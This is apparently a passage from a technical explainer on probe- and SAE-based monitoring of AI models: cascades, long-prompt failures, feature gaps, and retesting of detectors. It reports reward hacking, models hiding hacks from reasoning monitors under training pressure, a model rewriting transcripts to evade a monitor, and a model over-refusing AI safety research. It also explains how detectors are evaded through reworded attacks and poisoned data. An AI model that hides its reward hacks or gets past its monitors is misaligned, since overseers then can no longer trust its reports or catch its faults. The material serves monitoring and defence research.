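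This probe uses the activations from every layer, and versions that used fewer layers did worse. Reading them during a conversation still takes little compute, but storing them would multiply the 8 petabytes by the number of layers. For training, the researchers therefore recommend computing activations as needed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* recommends saving activations for probes that use one layer, because this makes it much faster to try new designs.

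A cascade can also make a search of old logs affordable. Suppose a developer has 10 million transcripts of 5,000 tokens each, with probe scores saved from the original conversations. Having GLM-5.3 Flash read them all at CloudGPU's price would cost about $6,750. Having it read only the 5.5% with the highest probe scores would cost about $370. However, the model never reads transcripts that score below the probe's threshold, so the cascade can't have higher recall than the probe. The threshold should be low enough to let through many false alarms, since at this stage they only use extra compute.

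### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues' probes show why the first detector in a cascade doesn't have to be good enough to use alone. The probes detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The researchers trained them on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, most of which contain real text. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

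At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best LLM judge. The probes caught far more at false-positive rates of 20 to 40%. Rates that high would be useless for blocking users but can be acceptable when a flag only leads to a second check.

Their cascade sends the language model the texts whose probe scores are closest to the median, then averages the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second stage, sending 40% of the texts worked as well as sending all of them. Savings were typically two- to threefold, much less than Anthropic's, because the language model still reads a large share of the text.

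Choosing texts near the median score would work badly in most deployment logs. Half of the test examples were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly where the probe was least certain. If only one conversation in 10,000 has the property, a conversation with a median score almost certainly lacks it, and running the judge on it would be wasteful. A developer would need to send the highest-scoring conversations to the judge instead.

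Adding as few as 32 labelled examples also improved the probes considerably when the examples came from the kind of text they were to monitor. A developer can therefore start with artificial examples and retrain the probe on the first real cases that the second stage confirms.

### Very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google paper, reports that probes trained on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. Google trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. It then tested them on prompts that mostly had more than 900,000 tokens, made by adding a harmful request to large amounts of ordinary code.

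A probe that averages over all the tokens fails because the harmful ones are such a small part of the text. An attention probe should do better, since it learns which tokens to give more weight:

score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has processed it. The vector q determines how much weight the token gets, and v determines how harmful it looks. But many small weights can add up to more than one large one. Suppose one harmful token has q·y = 10 and v·y = 5, and both values are 0 for every other token. The harmful token's weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and each of the others has a weight of 1. The harmful token gets 96% of the total weight among 1,000 tokens, which gives a score of 4.8, but only 2% among a million, which gives a score of 0.1.

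The MultiMax probe instead takes the highest value of v·yⱼ for each of several vectors v and adds up the results. Ordinary text around the request can't lower this score, no matter how much of it there is. But a million tokens also give a million chances for a harmless one to score high by accident. As a compromise, the "max of rolling means" attention probe calculates the weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result, so one misleading token has less effect.

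The table shows results for some of the detectors. The last column is a combined score from nine tests, with false alarms on ordinary prompts weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with averaging | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
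| Max of rolling means attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as LLM judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. One reason is that the training set's activations don't fit in the chips' memory. With 4,096 entries per token, the activations for a single million-token prompt would take up about 8 gigabytes. Changing the probe's design gave nearly the same accuracy without this expense.

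Google's researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve arrived at a version of MultiMax by itself. Its best design did about as well as the rolling-means probe.

Their cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one, and Gemini classifies the rest. To set the thresholds, the researchers start with every prompt assigned to Gemini, then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of the probe's score ranking. At each step, they choose the end that adds the least error per Gemini call saved. Sometimes the error falls because the probe is right where Gemini is wrong.

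With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The setting with the lowest error sent fewer than 10% of prompts to Flash, although the paper gives the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error ranges overlap, so the saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy. The work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but none of the detectors tested is secure against deliberate attacks.

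### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten needed to find and remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to its AI agents before processing them further. It couldn't reuse the main model's activations, so Goodfire built SAE probes that run on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one. Every message therefore has to pass through an additional 8 billion parameters.

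Goodfire reports that this is still 10 times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini as a judge and 500 times cheaper than using Claude Opus 4.1, with similar accuracy. But the comparison dates from 2025. The savings might disappear against the cheapest judges on the November 2026 price list, although Goodfire didn't test whether those models are accurate enough.

A fairer test of the method is the comparison with the same 8-billion-parameter model used as a judge. Prompting it to find the personal data gave an F1 score of 51%, and the SAE probe on its activations reached 96%. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

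F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model's activations held information that the prompt did not elicit. Some of the gap must also come from the probe's training on labelled examples, which the judge did not have.

The probe reads messages in overlapping pieces of up to 128 tokens, which avoids the trouble Google had with long prompts. This works because a phone number is recognisable without much context, but it would work less well for misbehaviour that develops over a whole conversation.

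A much smaller text classifier, fine-tuned on the same artificial examples, found as many exact matches as the SAE probe and more partial ones. For this task alone, it would probably have been cheaper. Goodfire argues for the probe on the grounds that a company usually needs more than one detector. Once the reader is running, each additional probe adds almost no cost and leaves the existing ones unchanged, while adding a task to the text classifier requires retraining it or running another model.

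## What does the search miss, and how well does it withstand evasion?

Even when nobody is trying to evade it, a search can miss relevant texts because the SAE has no feature for the concept, or has one that is active on only some of those texts. These failures are easy to overlook because a search that misses its target returns the same empty or harmless-looking list as a search for something that isn't there.

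### Concepts without a feature

Goodfire's public SAEs lack some concepts because the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before releasing its tools. Goodfire says it removed about 3.5% of the features for Llama 3.3 70B and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, although both figures include dead features, which are never active. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, which the SAEs had learned from chatbot conversations in their training data.

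For the larger model, the 3.5% removed is about 2,300 features. About 4,000 had no label when Jiang and colleagues used that SAE, so the removals probably explain only some of the missing labels. Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for the removed features. If a search without them fails to find violent or explicit text, the cause may be this SAE more than the method. A probe avoids the problem because it uses the raw activations.

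Rare concepts can be missing from an SAE's features even if nobody removed them. SAE training minimises the average error over all tokens, so a feature's value depends on how often it is useful. A feature that lowers the error by 2 on one token in 1,000 improves the average by 0.002, while one that lowers it by 20 on one token in 10 million improves the average by only 0.000002. When features are limited, training will favour the common concept, although a developer may care much more about the rare one.

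### When one feature absorbs another's cases

An SAE can also learn a general feature that is inactive on some of the cases it should cover. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a maths feature that may be inactive on text about algebra because an algebra feature is active instead. Researchers call this feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the activation is m on general maths text and m + g on algebra text, where m and g are perpendicular and have length 1. The SAE could represent algebra text with a maths feature in direction m and an algebra feature in direction g, each with strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. With absorption, the maths feature is inactive and the algebra feature has direction (m + g)/√2 and strength √2. The reconstruction is just as exact, but the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

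The maths feature's label would not reveal the gap, because the feature would still be active on plenty of other maths. A developer who searches with a general fraud feature could miss invoice fraud in the same way. Searching with several related features reduces the risk. A second SAE may help too, because training the same SAE again with a different random seed can produce different features, and possibly different gaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this instability among the known problems of SAEs.

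### Precise features that miss most cases

Labels are based on passages that activated a feature, so they carry no information about similar passages that didn't. Tian and colleagues measured how common such misses are. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, including the ten with the strongest response. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new passages with the same property, and the researchers counted how many activated the feature:

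sensitivity = (new passages that activate the feature) / (all new passages)

The language model received only the passages, not the feature's label. In early tests, including labels made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Among the features that passed the researchers' filters, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. A search with one of those 23 features would return texts that fit its label but miss at least four fifths of similar texts.

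The new passages might have been poor imitations, so people compared them with the feature's real examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, and 83% of the passages that had activated it.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. The researchers found the same trend in seven SAE designs. A larger SAE covers more concepts, but each feature tends to miss more of the passages it should detect.

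These averages leave out 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, which have a million features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and any that often became inactive when they shortened its examples. The excluded features include the rare ones that matter most in a search for rare behaviour. A feature with high sensitivity can also still miss some of what a developer is looking for. For example, the "living room" feature that missed French translations could score perfectly on new English passages.

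Low sensitivity matters less when a behaviour recurs. The chances of catching it accumulate, just as the chances of a false alarm do, so a feature with 20% sensitivity has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten instances in a transcript. This assumes that the misses are independent. If the feature misses every instance of a certain kind, more instances of that kind won't raise the chance of detection.

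### The topic of deception and the practice of it

A feature that is active on every text about deception may still be useless for finding lies. To check whether a feature tracks lying or just the topic of deception, researchers need examples of texts that discuss deception without lying and texts that lie without discussing it. The activation strengths in this table are invented.

| | Honest text | Deceptive text |
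|---|---|---|
| About deception | An article on a fraud trial: 6 | A swindler's false denial of fraud: 7 |
| About something else | An accurate sales report: 0.5 | A report of 60 sales when the records show 40: 1.5 |

Changing the topic raises the feature's average strength by 5.5, while changing honest text to deceptive text raises it by only 1. A search with a threshold of 3 would flag the article and miss the false report. Someone who compared only the swindler's denial with the accurate report would not notice this problem.

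Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a similar check on probes that detect cyberattacks. It uses "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. The max of rolling means attention probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. The topic affected an LLM judge even more, with Gemini 2.5 Flash flagging 14.1% of the hard negatives and 0.3% of the coding prompts.

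One linear probe, which rated each conversation by the highest running average of its token scores, caught 95% of conversations that gradually turned into attacks. It also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, so it was mostly detecting the topic rather than the attacks.

For deception, a stricter test asks the same question with and without a reason for the model to lie and compares the answers, as the MASK benchmark does. Steering can also help, but an effect on behaviour doesn't prove that a feature marks the practice it is named for. For example, amplifying the feature for unsafe code in Claude Mythos Preview made the model refuse more often.

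### People who reword their requests

A user can also word a harmful request to evade detection. Google tested its detectors on ordinary attacks, on the same attacks altered with publicly known jailbreaks, and on a third set that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to be less obvious. A language model checked that the rewritten prompts still led to harmful responses. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed.

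| Detector | Ordinary attacks | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with averaging | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Max of rolling means attention probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's best design | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as LLM judge | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as LLM judge | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

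The rolling-means probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than ordinary attacks, perhaps because obvious tampering is itself suspicious. But it missed nearly five times as many of the rewritten attacks as of the ordinary ones, so good results on known jailbreaks are weak evidence that a probe will catch attacks with new wording.

Flash missed half as many rewritten attacks as the probe, but in a cascade it could not catch those that the probe had confidently cleared. Google's researchers acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and earlier work they cite showed that attackers can get past most existing defences if they know about them.

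One advantage of searching stored logs over blocking requests is that the search gives users no immediate feedback. A blocked user learns right away that one wording failed and can try another. Tests by Anthropic suggest how much feedback matters. The company took training transcripts containing reward hacks that a key part of its monitoring reliably detected, and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to make the hacks less noticeable. With one attempt, detection became less frequent, but every hack still appeared often enough for the monitor to rate it as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

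### People who plant data

Someone who plants training data may get only one attempt, but can prepare it carefully. If the developer screens data with a public reader model and a public SAE, the attacker can run the same screening in advance. Private probes make this harder, but the attacker can still use a similar model as a substitute.

A more basic problem is that some documents are harmful only in combination. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic separates problems that should leave visible signs in the data, such as examples that directly reward cheating, from those that may not. The second group includes unbalanced data in which every example looks benign but the whole set teaches the model something unwanted. A search that scores documents one at a time would miss this, however good its features are. Comparing whole datasets has a better chance of finding it, as with the differences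 between Qwen models that made OLMo 3 sycophantic.

Anthropic reports that it can't definitively rule out data poisoning. It considers unbalanced data a less severe risk at current capability levels, because it has no reason to expect the resulting faults to be consistent or strategic. An attacker who chose the data might produce a more consistent fault than an accident would.

### Training against a monitor

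A detector also loses value when a developer uses its output to train the model. If the reward includes a penalty for flagged behaviour, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses. Suppose a detector has recall r, and training leaves a share k of the detected cases while the undetected cases stay as common as before. The detector's new recall is

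r′ = rk / (rk + 1 − r)

If a detector catches 90 of 100 reward hacks and training then eliminates nine tenths of the ones the detector catches, 9 detectable hacks and 10 undetectable ones remain. Recall drops from 90% to 47%, even though the model hasn't learned to hide anything. The developer sees 90% fewer flags, but the number of hacks has fallen by only 81%. If undetected hacks still earn a high reward, training may also make them more common.

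Google saw something similar with written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts mentioned in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution characteristics associated with reward hacking increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

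Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 89 would have appeared in the reasoning. By the end there would be 126 hacks, and about 80 would appear in the reasoning. A monitor that relied on those mentions would show a 10% drop in hacks, even though the actual number had risen by 26%.

The run was small and separate from any production model. In a comparable run where the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the penalty as the cause. But such penalties don't always backfire. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that adding a monitor of written reasoning to the reward can make agents more capable and better aligned when the optimisation is light.

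Google's result is only indirect evidence about activations. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it, but it probably still has to represent the shortcut internally, so activations might be harder to disguise. But training can change how the model represents a concept, while a probe's direction stays fixed. Bhalla and colleagues' method subtracts a concept's measured strength from the reward, so training favours anything that lowers the measurement. Even when the method improves behaviour, a developer shouldn't use the same feature to confirm the improvement.

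### Keeping detectors out of training

Anthropic uses the term "Goodharting" for a model learning to do well on a particular evaluation without behaving better in comparable situations. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. This can happen even if the developer never trains the model directly on the evaluation. If a developer tries 20 useless fixes and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the evaluation by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

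To limit this, Anthropic uses three separate sets of data. It holds out its outer layer of oversight, which consists of monitoring during training, audits and monitoring after deployment. When staff find a problem through that layer, they build a small fixed evaluation that reproduces it and use the evaluation to compare possible fixes. The training examples come from a third source. In one case, Mythos Preview's developers found that the model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. They traced the refusals to stylistic features of unbalanced training data and corrected the balance without training on any such requests.

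The separation between training and monitoring can fail by accident. Anthropic's policy is not to train against monitors that use activations or written reasoning, but a technical error let the reward code read Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error affected two earlier models. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

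If a developer removes every training example that a probe flags, any harmful examples left are ones the probe missed. A model that learns from them may misbehave in ways the probe also misses. Anthropic treats filters with access to written reasoning as an exception to its policy, which suggests that it sees the same risk. Developers should therefore use one detector to clean the data and a different one to check the trained model.

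### Combining and retesting detectors

Using several detectors helps only if they miss different cases. Google's rolling-means probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. If their errors were independent, flagging every prompt that either detector flagged would reduce the misses to about 9%. If the probe also missed everything Flash missed, the combined figure would still be 20.7%. Combining detectors also adds false alarms. The two together would flag about 20% of the hard negatives if their errors were independent. Two probes trained on the same examples and the same layer are especially likely to miss the same cases, so a text-based judge is usually a more useful second detector.

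Text and activations are also vulnerable to different changes in the models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain why written reasoning is becoming less informative. Better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write. Both abilities, however, are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. Activation searches don't rely on what a model writes, but text is still needed for cases like Mythos Preview's careless deletions. Transcripts on which the text and activation checks disagree deserve priority in human review.

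Detectors also need retesting whenever the model, the SAE or the kind of text changes. Tian and colleagues' method is a convenient start, but ten new passages per feature give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. A feature active on all ten could still have a true sensitivity as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The test passages should include hard negatives and newly reworded cases, because a detector can keep passing an old test after users have changed how they phrase their requests.
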